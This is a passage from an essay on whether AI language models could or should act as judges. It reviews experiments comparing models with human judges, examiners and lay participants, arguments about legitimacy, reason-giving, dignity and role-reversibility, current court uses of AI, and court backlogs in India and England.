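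Language models may help apply such rules by predicting how people understand the words. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a textualist (someone who interprets laws by the ordinary meaning of their words) argues that models could be very good at this if they learned from real experiments on the subject. Pruss and Allen reply in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a judge still has to make discretionary choices to get from a model's answer to a legal meaning. In the trampoline case, for example, a judge could ask about the trampoline itself or about the digging needed to install it. The answers might differ, and how people use words cannot show which question the insurance policy raises.

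The gap is wider for a word like "reasonable". *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness, and cites a long dispute over whether the word describes what people do or what they ought to do. In an American case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An accurate prediction of what tug owners usually did would have supported the opposite result.

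### Claims that machines cannot judge

Some writers think machines cannot do this work, while others think machines should not do it, however capable they become. Giving machines legal problems can test only the first claim.

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A risk score cannot do this, because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Binns recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency. Two magistrates could each carefully consider the 23-year-old's case and still reach opposite results. He also warns of a new inequality if officials look closely at some people's cases and leave the rest to the machine.

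The claim is open to question because judges generalise too, as Chiao's comparison of bail hearings showed, and because a language model can respond to a reason that appears in only one file. Both the model and the judge learned their general abilities from other texts.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a deeper objection in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which requires commitment to the world and responsibility for getting it right. A person with judgement cares whether the record matches what happened. On Smith's account, "missed court date" is only a symbol to a reckoning system, which has no stake in whether the defendant was actually in a cell that day.

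If this claim is about what goes on inside a machine, no test of the machine's rulings could refute it. But the claim also suggests that machines will do badly when a case calls for more than matching facts to familiar categories, and researchers can test that.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. These cases often depend on whether a restriction was "necessary in a democratic society", a very open phrase. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's in 22 cases. The model almost always went through the four steps of the court's analysis. The students' average ratings for the thoroughness of the steps ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, depending on the model's instructions. Raina and colleagues nevertheless call the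 analyses complete in structure but shallow in substance.

The model was less impressive at predicting the result. It was right in 77 or 82 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for always guessing that the state had violated the right. The instructions that produced the most thorough reasoning did not improve the predictions. The model also had an easier task than the court, because it received a summary of the facts that the court had written after hearing both sides.

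*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Thai mock bar examination in which eight models and 42 law students and practitioners answered three essay questions. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a machine. The models averaged 13.1 marks out of 30 and the people 12.0. Three of the eight models reached the usual pass mark of 15, as did 15 of the 42 people. The models did worst on a question that required separating the rules for managing a partnership from the rules on its debts to outsiders.

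Models have done better at explaining law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 American law professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they rated the models' answers well above those of other professors (Stanford University, 2026). They flagged 3.5 per cent of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1 per cent of the other professors' answers (Salinas et al., 2026). Explaining a doctrine to a student is easier than deciding a disputed case, but the questions often had no single correct answer.

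These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot produce legal reasoning about open questions. They are compatible with the weaker claim that models reason less well than a good court when a case requires weighing competing interests. But none of these studies included a case like the ambulance, where a capable decider should depart from a rule's clear wording.

### A war crimes appeal

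Two experiments by researchers in Chicago address that question more directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges (the original study reports 32).

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment using an adapted version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Judges had 55 minutes to read the papers and decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and whether the lower court's decision fitted a weak precedent or conflicted with it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per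 cent between the two defendants. The experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

GPT-4o did the reverse. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded to the same case in this way too. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules and ignores other considerations.

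They also argued that the judges had the better approach. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes, they wrote that human judges can depart from rules when following them would have morally or socially bad outcomes. They took the model's resemblance to students as a sign that it was a worse judge, since few people think students judge better than professionals.

That inference is weak. Experience on the bench does not necessarily improve a judge's decisions, and these judges' written reasons count against them. According to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges did not mention the defendants' characteristics and wrote instead about the precedent and other legal and policy points. A judge doing equity in Aristotle's sense could explain why the lawmaker would have wanted an exception, but these judges either did not notice what had influenced them or chose not to admit it. The defendant's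 appeal as a person also had no bearing on the legal issue they were deciding.

### A car accident in another state

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism: Rules, Standards, and Judge AI*, the two researchers gave GPT-5 a more ordinary problem. It came from *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim about a car accident.

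Each judge had to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. The choice could determine whether a cap limited the plaintiff's damages. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in this case was the state where both parties lived, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The researchers also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic.

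GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. According to the Czech magazine Computertrends, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50 each. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The researchers counted any departure from the apparent law as an error, but they acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. On this reading, the judges were softening the law for an injured person. A 2021 version of Klerman and Spamann's paper offers some support for this, reporting that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap.

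A score near 50 per cent fits that reading well. Suppose the law requires full compensation in half of the versions of the case and a cap in the other half. A judge who always awards full compensation will then follow the law exactly half the time, which is also the score expected from tossing a coin.

But a habit of following the older rule about the place of the accident would produce the same score. Spamann and Klerman (2023) found that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to follow that rule instead. If every judge did this, those sitting in Wyoming would all be right, and those sitting in South Dakota would be wrong whenever the accident happened outside the state where the parties lived. Those errors would come from applying the old rule by mistake, not from mercy, and would sometimes leave the plaintiff with less money.

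Both habits probably affected the judges' decisions. The judges departed from the law even under Wyoming's rule, which gave them no discretion to do so, and the University of Chicago's account of Posner's lecture on the experiments mentions occasional factual and legal mistakes. GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models, followed the law about as often as the judges did, and nobody has suggested that it was wisely softening the rules, so departures from the law are not in themselves evidence of good judgement.

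The result therefore shows that judges are unreliable at a technical task current models can do well. It is weaker evidence about hard cases, because the problem had an answer the researchers could mark as correct. The original experiment had also been public for years, so GPT-5's training data may have included discussions of it. And federal judges usually have clerks to research such points.

### Answers that depend on the instructions

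*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested more directly how decisions are made when a rule conflicts with a fair result. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced the legal rules against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by what was just disregarded the rules. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

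So these models could recognise an unjust result when told to look for one, but they lacked the skill Aristotle had in mind, a sense of when injustice should override the rule. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a lot of power. A court that told its model to "apply the park rules" might fine the ambulance driver, while one that told it to "decide justly" might let in everyone with a good story. The three models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may strike a better balance. Legally irrelevant facts can also influence models. The ones in Liu's study awarded more damages against prestigious companies.

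*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question about what a legal text covers could drastically change a model's answer, and that the answers often differed from people's judgements. This is compatible with GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident, because a model can be very consistent when legal doctrine determines the answer but inconsistent about whether a scooter is a vehicle. Unfortunately, judges are most likely to want help with the second kind of question.

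Different models can also give opposite answers while each remains consistent. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 answers from five models to a classic problem in contract law. A seller receives a better offer and could break the original contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still make a profit. According to Vanderbilt Law School, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases, and these were the two extremes. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more willing to recommend a breach and others less.

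Lawyers have argued about this problem for over a century, so neither answer is a mistake. But a court that bought one of these models would be choosing a side, perhaps without knowing it. If every court used the same model, every litigant would get the same answer, but it would have been the opposite answer if the courts had bought the other model.

### The missing minority in the Thai examination

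In the second part of the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined a question on which most models agreed. They asked three trained examiners and 26 models to mark 15 of the examination essays, giving them all the same essays, questions, official answers and marking rules.

The people and the models gave similar marks to most essays, but not to three about when a company is bound by its director's acts. In those three, the candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the code that protects outsiders who act in good faith. The marking rules allow 7 or 8 marks out of 10 for a correct answer with good reasoning, and at most 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning. The rules are open-textured, as statutes can be, because they do not settle which description applies when an answer omits a decisive section.

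Two examiners gave these essays between 6 and 8 marks. The third gave them 1, 1 and 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and three marked between that range and the strict examiner's. The remaining model, the small GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner with an average of 2.3, but even it did not consistently mark within the strict range. The three models that the researchers studied most closely mentioned the missing section every time they explained a mark for these essays, so they had not simply overlooked the omission.

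This is more surprising if the strict reading is common among examiners. If one examiner in three holds it, and each model is like an examiner picked at random, the chance that none of the 26 models would take the strict view is (2/3)²⁶, or about 1 in 38,000. If only one examiner in 20 holds it, the chance is 0.95²⁶, or about 26 per cent, and the result would be unremarkable. A panel of three is too small to show which share is closer to the truth. The finding is suggestive, but it depends on three essays and one dissenter.

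The same pattern is plausible elsewhere, because developers often choose a model for marking or judging that agrees well with a panel of people. A model that shared the minority's view would agree less with the panel's average, so developers would reject it.

Losing minority readings matters because they sometimes become the law. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, with a single justice dissenting. In 1954 the court ruled unanimously against segregation in schools. A program trained in 1900 to reproduce the accepted reading would probably have kept applying it.

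Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman developed this concern in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). They distinguish equitable justice, in which judges adapt legal principles as they decide particular cases, from codified justice, in which courts value standard procedures and uniform results. They expect AI to push courts towards codified justice, partly because uniformity is easiest for AI to provide. As machines take over, the public may also lose interest in how courts decide, and fewer people will be able to object when a settled rule no longer makes sense.

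Human courts can also keep the law from changing, since lower courts must follow precedent even when they think it wrong. Legislatures can change a statute whether people or programs apply it. A court could also ask a model to write the best case for the minority view, which might bring out more dissent than an overworked judge would. The risk is greatest if many courts rely on one model's first answer.

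### Reasons to keep human judges anyway

Suppose that future models balance rules and fairness as well as the best judges do. Several writers would still object to replacing the judges.

Endicott and Yeung discuss proposals to replace general laws with personalised commands that a computer works out for each individual. A phone could tell one driver to stay under 60 and a more skilful driver to stay under 75. Endicott and Yeung are open to some uses, such as adjusting drink-driving rules to each person's impairment. But they argue that the state must leave people to run certain parts of their own lives, and that the community must act through officials and institutions that can give reasons for what they do.

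They explain the first limit with wills. Making a will is something you do, and the law gives effect to that act rather than to a guess about your wishes. This holds even though a computer might infer from your data how you would like your property divided, perhaps more accurately than an old will would show. They make the same point by imagining a system that registers two people as married because it predicts that they will be happy. They do not object to a computer that suggests partners or drafts a will, since you can ignore the suggestion or rewrite the draft.

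The second limit applies to courts. A community that enforces the output of a pattern-matching program has not decided the dispute for reasons it can defend to the loser. This argument is strongest against the employment program, which only forecasts rulings. It applies less clearly to a language model that writes out reasons, if an elected legislature has authorised its use and a public body answers for its mistakes.

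*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) replies that fluent text is not enough to make a ruling legitimate. Readers accept a judge's opinion because they take it to show someone working from legal sources towards a persuasive conclusion, and a model can produce similar words without doing that work. According to the University of Chicago, Posner raises the related doubt that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. But the same was true of the judges in the war crimes experiment. Their opinions discussed precedent, which had no detectable effect on their votes, and did not mention the defendant, who did affect them. If a ruling is legitimate only when its stated reasons are the ones that produced it, many human rulings are not legitimate either.

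John Tasioulas is more cautious in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks debate about AI judges has focused too much on whether their rulings would be correct. The process also matters, including whether someone can answer for the decision and whether the judge and the person judged have a reciprocal relationship. He does not conclude that a machine should never replace a judge. Correctness and speed might matter more than an answerable judge in a small claim about a late parcel, but few people would accept that trade for a prison sentence.

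In the lecture that the University of Chicago describes, Posner said he would want a person to decide even a case so close that a coin toss could settle it, because people could then argue about the result. His argument is attractive for an appeal that will shape the law for years, since people can criticise the judge's reasons and a later court can reject them. It is weaker for a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes and that nobody will write about.

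### How courts and arbitrators use AI now

Judges use AI most often for legal research. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey in which more than 60 per cent of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) adds that about 22 per cent of respondents used such tools weekly or daily. Their most common purposes were legal research (30 per cent) and reviewing documents (15.5 per cent). The judges reported that others in their chambers, such as clerks, used AI more often for legal research (39.8 per cent) and about as often for reviewing documents (16.7 per cent).

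Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that people remain involved at every stage, including the final award. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, leads the work. Endicott and Yeung's objection to machine courts is weaker here, because two companies that choose this procedure are arranging their own affairs. It would be stronger if a business put the same procedure in the small print of a consumer contract.

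As of 2026, the Los Angeles Superior Court is piloting a tool called Learned Hand, named after the judge in the tugboat case. It summarises filings and helps to draft analysis, but the judge hearing the case remains responsible for the ruling.

Frankfurt's local court hears thousands of claims each year from airline passengers whose flights were late or cancelled. In a pilot that began in 2021, the court tested a program called Frauke, which extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and suggests passages from earlier judgments. The judge chooses the passages and decides the case.

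Claims for delayed flights suit a machine because European law fixes the compensation by distance, at between €250 and €600. But the airline does not have to pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay and it could not have avoided them. Courts have had to work out what that phrase covers, and the European Court of Justice has held that a bird strike can qualify but an ordinary technical fault usually does not. The software Frauke can find the passage that judges normally use for a bird strike. When an airline offers an excuse that no court has considered, the judge has to decide whether the phrase covers it.

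Estonia has an electronic procedure for collecting simple debts, in which the creditor files a claim online and the court sends the debtor a payment order. If the debtor objects and the creditor pursues the claim, a human judge hears the case. Estonia is often wrongly cited as the country that went furthest in letting machines decide cases. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" to decide claims of less than €7,000, but in 2022 the ministry stated that no such project existed.

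## Hearing the person and giving reasons

In Estonia, a debtor who disputes an electronic payment order can end up before a judge. The hearing can bring out new facts, such as a receipt for a payment that the creditor forgot, and it lets the debtor contest the claim. It also ends with reasons that the debtor can answer in an appeal, and it makes a particular person answerable for the result. People who say that everyone deserves a hearing usually have all four of these in mind, but a machine may be able to provide only some of them.

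### What a machine could provide

A language model could collect new facts if a court let it question the defendant. Giving the defendant a chance to contest the decision is more demanding than collecting facts. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication is distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, point out that on this view a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot adjudicate.

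The PSA fails this test on its own. A defence lawyer could argue that it is unfair to count a missed hearing when the summons went to an old address, but the points would stay the same. A language model can change its ruling after reading such an argument, but this is useful only if good arguments change its rulings more often than bad ones do. A court could check this by giving the model the same case with a strong argument, with a weak argument and with no argument.

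Some courts also expect the decision-maker to consider the arguments personally. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, discussed in Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a minister had relied on a summary of submissions about land that First Nations women considered sacred. The judges held that the minister had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them. Pasquale accepts that no minister can read everything (another case involved more than 700 pages) but thinks a responsible person needs to consider the core arguments. This standard would rule out leaving all the reading to a human assistant as well as to a machine.

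Any language model can produce plausible-sounding reasons, but a person can answer them only if they are specific. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, distinguish several kinds of explanation. A letter refusing a nursery place might say only that the office applied the regulations, which gives the parent nothing to dispute. A causal explanation would be that the nurseries the parent chose have no free places. A counterfactual explanation would identify what would have changed the result, such as choosing nurseries further away.

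A bail score allows both kinds of specific explanation. In the invented county, the causal explanation is that the 23-year-old has 6 points because of their age and two missed court dates. The counterfactual explanation is that with one missed date they would have had 4 points and gone home. From the second, the defendant can see straight away that it is worth proving they were in custody on a missed date.

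Nobody can discipline a program or vote it out of office, so some person or institution has to answer for what it decides. Pasquale describes Nevada's plan to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from the hearing transcript and the evidence. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee misses an invented fact in the draft, a court may be unable to correct the error, because courts there defer to the referee's findings. The claimant would know who signed the ruling, but the referee might not be able to explain it.

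Pasquale does not demand a full hearing for every decision. If a video shows a driver running a red light, a short description is enough, and a computer can issue a fishing licence as long as the applicant can easily appeal to a person. He thinks such simple, low-stakes cases are relatively rare in public administration.

### Reasons written after the decision

A stated reason may have led to a decision, or the decision-maker may have thought of it afterwards. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, the judges' opinions discussed a precedent that had made no detectable difference to their decisions, so the opinions were at least partly rationalisations, even if the judges sincerely believed them.

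The difference between the stated reason and the real one matters to a person who wants to respond. Suppose a magistrate detains the 23-year-old because she dislikes their manner, but gives two missed court dates as her reason. The defendant proves that they were in custody on one of those dates, but this doesn't address her dislike of them, and she finds another reason.

Reasons written after a decision still have some use. A higher court can check whether they justify the result, and a judge who cannot write a convincing opinion may change her ruling. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, explain that people expect written reasons to limit judges' discretion and make them think more carefully. They also note that many rulings come without detailed reasons.

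With a simple risk score, anyone can see what produced the number. A language model is harder to interpret because it can generate a persuasive explanation for a ruling that depended on something else. Even if the model generates the explanation before the ruling, the ruling may not depend on it. A court can test the explanation by running the same case many times with one detail changed. If the model's stated reason for detaining a defendant is two missed court dates, but it still orders detention when the file shows none, the missed dates were not necessary for the result.

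Spamann and Klöhn used the same idea on judges, but they had to compare different people, because a judge who has read one version of a case cannot forget it. Models have an advantage here, because the same model can be tested on each version with no memory of the other. This kind of test can show which facts affected a ruling, but not whether the model gave them the right weight.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that even a perfect imitation of a judge would lack the right kind of reason for its rulings. The paper describes an imaginary "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. If the monster rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, it can say only that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. That answer explains how the ruling came about,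 but it is not even an attempt to justify making Tom pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks any AI that works from correlations has this problem, however accurate it becomes.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has defended AI judges by arguing that an opinion should be judged by its persuasiveness, however a machine produced it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many disputes several results could be justified, and one becomes right partly because a fair process chose it. A court that decided by the position of the planets and then found good arguments for the result would not be using a fair process. Having human judges check each ruling would make the machine redundant, because to check sincerely they would have to decide the case again.

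One objection is that human judgement also comes from physical processes in the brain, which are not reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that brain cells should be compared with a computer's circuits, and a person's reasoning with an algorithm's statistics.

That answer seems too quick for language models. If reasoning can emerge from brain cells, anyone who claims that it cannot emerge from statistical calculations needs a further argument. A model whose rulings reliably changed with the quality of the legal arguments would be doing at least part of what people mean by deciding for reasons. The thought experiment, like Endicott and Yeung's objection, is more convincing against a program that only forecasts rulings.

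### Dignity and the prejudiced judge

Some objections would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than judges and accurately explained their decisions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hearings respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. A defendant who is only an input to a calculation does not get this respect. *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) reports that participants worried about indignity, arbitrariness and generalisation when they considered decisions by algorithms.

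However, a human hearing can be degrading too. A magistrate may interrupt the defendant, mock their accent or spend the hearing looking at the next file. Meeting the defendant in person also gives the magistrate more chances to act on prejudice. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that computers might seem more impartial than judges, because they would give the same result on the same facts whatever a person's race or wealth, unless someone programmed them to be biased. The COMPAS dispute shows how much that exception matters.

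A person who expects prejudice may reasonably prefer a machine, because being ignored by a traffic camera is less insulting than being singled out by a police officer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, cite an experiment on traffic enforcement in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to an officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers.

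The argument from dignity supports a hearing before an attentive person, which many defendants do not get now, but it does not justify preferring a tired or hostile judge to a consistent program. If the result depends on which magistrate is on duty, as in Harris County, it is hard to see how anybody is being treated with respect.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy the person judging should be someone who could also be judged. A juror who sends a defendant to prison lives under the same criminal law and could one day be the defendant. This makes judgement a form of self-rule, because citizens hold a power over others that others could hold over them. A machine cannot go to prison, so it does not share this risk.

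The argument gives a reason to keep some human judges even if machines become better by every practical measure. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that sharing the risk makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten one prison sentence in ten, but few people would call that merciful.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the worry is that a decision-maker who risks nothing will be careless with other people's freedom, an elected legislature could set the program's limits and independent auditors could check for needless detentions. On this view, AI judges may not need to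 be vulnerable to their own rules, even though human judges do.

Role-reversibility is also weaker in practice than in theory. A magistrate with a salary and a permanent address could be arrested, but being unable to afford bail is unlikely ever to keep her in jail. Imagining herself as the defendant may make her merciful, but she will probably find that easier when the defendant resembles her.

The argument is most persuasive for juries, whose members come from the public and return to it. But it does not settle whether a defendant should accept a higher chance of wrongful conviction so that another citizen can decide the case.

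### The weight jurors bear

Chakravarti, who studies juries, thinks the discomfort of judging is part of what makes a verdict legitimate. She begins with *Mercy*, a 2026 film about an AI court in which an accused man must lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent to avoid execution. She argues that jurors have to consider the quality of their doubt as well as its amount. Their doubt may mean that they need more discussion or that the evidence is too weak. They also have to live with the possibility that they have punished an innocent person.

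Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the rule of proof beyond reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of judging, a task they believed belonged to God. The rule let them convict without claiming to be certain. Requiring a unanimous verdict gave them further comfort, because the jurors shared the responsibility. Chakravarti sees a jury's verdict as a symbol of people's willingness to be accountable for a punishment.

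An innocent prisoner, however, gains little from knowing that the jurors suffered over the verdict. If a machine convicted fewer innocent people, keeping the jury would mean accepting more wrongful convictions for the sake of the jurors' moral experience. This resembles the choice between two justice systems that Enoch and colleagues describe. The moral burden is also lighter for each juror because twelve people share it. American juries generally do not have to give reasons, so a jury can bear a heavy moral responsibility and still give the defendant nothing specific to answer.

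A person who hesitates to punish may ask for another witness or refuse to convict under a cruel law. Chakravarti's argument is a good reason to keep people in charge of serious punishment, where a community does something terrible to one of its members. It has little force for parking fines, which trouble hardly anyone.

### How fair people find machine decisions

In the first of two experiments, Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans a story in which John Smith was refused a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision was reached. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

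Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was not detectably larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, which is surprising because sentencing involves much higher stakes and a moral judgement. A second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings varied). Many people therefore rated the algorithm as fairer than other people rated the judge.

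In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Each raised the ratings of humans and algorithms by about the same amount, so the gap remained when both followed the same procedure. But together they added about 0.58 points, the size of the gap, so an algorithm that held a hearing and made an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a judge who did neither. This comparison is relevant to bail courts that give defendants only a few minutes.

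In a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 29 per cent of the gap to beliefs about accuracy and 27 per cent to beliefs about thoroughness. They attributed only 12 per cent to whether the decider seemed to understand John's perspective, and 2 per cent to whether John seemed to have a voice. If this is right, people's main complaint about a machine judge is that it will do the job badly. The percentages rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test.

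Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a different pattern. They asked 1,598 Americans about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees, without saying how any case ended. Each participant saw one of four procedures:

| Who decides | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A person who always does a full analysis alongside the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| A person without an algorithm | 4.89 |
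| A person who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

The differences are small. The largest, between the top and bottom rows, has an effect size of r = 0.155, where 0 means no relationship. Participants thought the person and the algorithm were about equally accurate when working alone, and allowing for these beliefs hardly changed the algorithm's low rating. So accuracy may explain less of the dislike than the robot court study suggests. The participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and 63 per cent were men, so they may not represent the public well.

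Better explanations narrowed the gap between automated and human decisions in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, which used 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters refusing a refugee's transfer, a nursery place or admission to a master's course. Without specific reasons, automated decisions scored at least 0.47 points lower than human ones on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.17 points with a causal explanation and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. For university admission, the gap almost disappeared.

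This seems to conflict with the robot court study, in which understandable decisions helped judges and algorithms equally. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues told participants that somebody could follow the decider's reasoning, while Henning and Langenbach showed them the actual reason for the refusal. An explanation that addresses someone's own case may reassure them that a machine has looked at it.

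Earlier research by Binns et al. found weaker effects. In three experiments, the style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles, which people who receive a single letter from a welfare office cannot do.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that adding a person is the easiest way to close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 264 people rated a legal decision and only its stated source varied. Participants rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, in the procedure and in how the court treated people, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like human ones. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Letting a human make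 the final decision removed the gap even when that person barely examined the algorithm's recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

### When an unfair decision feels fair

People are more likely to obey the law and accept a loss in court when they think the procedure was fair. But these experiments measure reactions to short stories, mostly by people with nothing at stake. A procedure can also improve fairness ratings without improving the decisions.

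Henning and Langenbach included in their study a letter saying only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. This sentence raised fairness ratings by 0.35 points on average, about a third as much as a real causal explanation did. When a human official refused a university place, it did as well as a specific reason, although it gave the applicant no information that would help them challenge the refusal.

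The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues point to a more serious version of the problem, which they call human-washing. A court could add a judge who signs whatever the program recommends, and most people would think it as fair as an ordinary trial. Defendants might then appeal less often, so the program's errors would be harder to find. Conversely, a program that makes fewer mistakes than the judges it replaces may still seem unfair, and people may resist it.

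Attitudes could also change. The robot court experiments date from September 2020 and March 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Chen and colleagues expect evidence of greater accuracy could shrink or remove the gap. In some settings people already favour the machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey in which students considered an algorithm fairer than a human committee for university admissions. A scandal like the one over England's school grades could turn opinion against machines.

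A legislature that rejected AI judges only because the public disliked them would have no reason to keep them out if public opinion changed. The argument that somebody must answer for a prison sentence would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how people feel. Hearings also wouldn't improve just because people had got used to AI judges. To find out whether a hearing does more than reassure people, a court could record how often something the defendant says changes the result. If that almost never happens, defendants are being heard only in a formal sense, whether the judge is a human or an AI.

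## Deciding many cases quickly with one program

Other people wait while an official hears and decides one case. A program can decide thousands in that time, which helps anyone who urgently needs an answer. But it can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone stops it.

### What delay costs

In July 2026 India's law minister told parliament that 56.4 million cases were pending in the country's courts, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). Ministry of Law and Justice figures from a year earlier added up to about 53.1 million. More than 80,000 cases in the high courts and 81,275 in the district and lower courts were over 30 years old, according to Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*.

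The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). It finished 27,837 cases in the preceding three months, so at that rate it would need almost nine months to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived. The backlog was 38,108 in 2019, according to *Crown court backlog hits record 80,000 as system 'on brink of collapse'* (Elliott, 2026). The magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, had another 380,230 open cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026).

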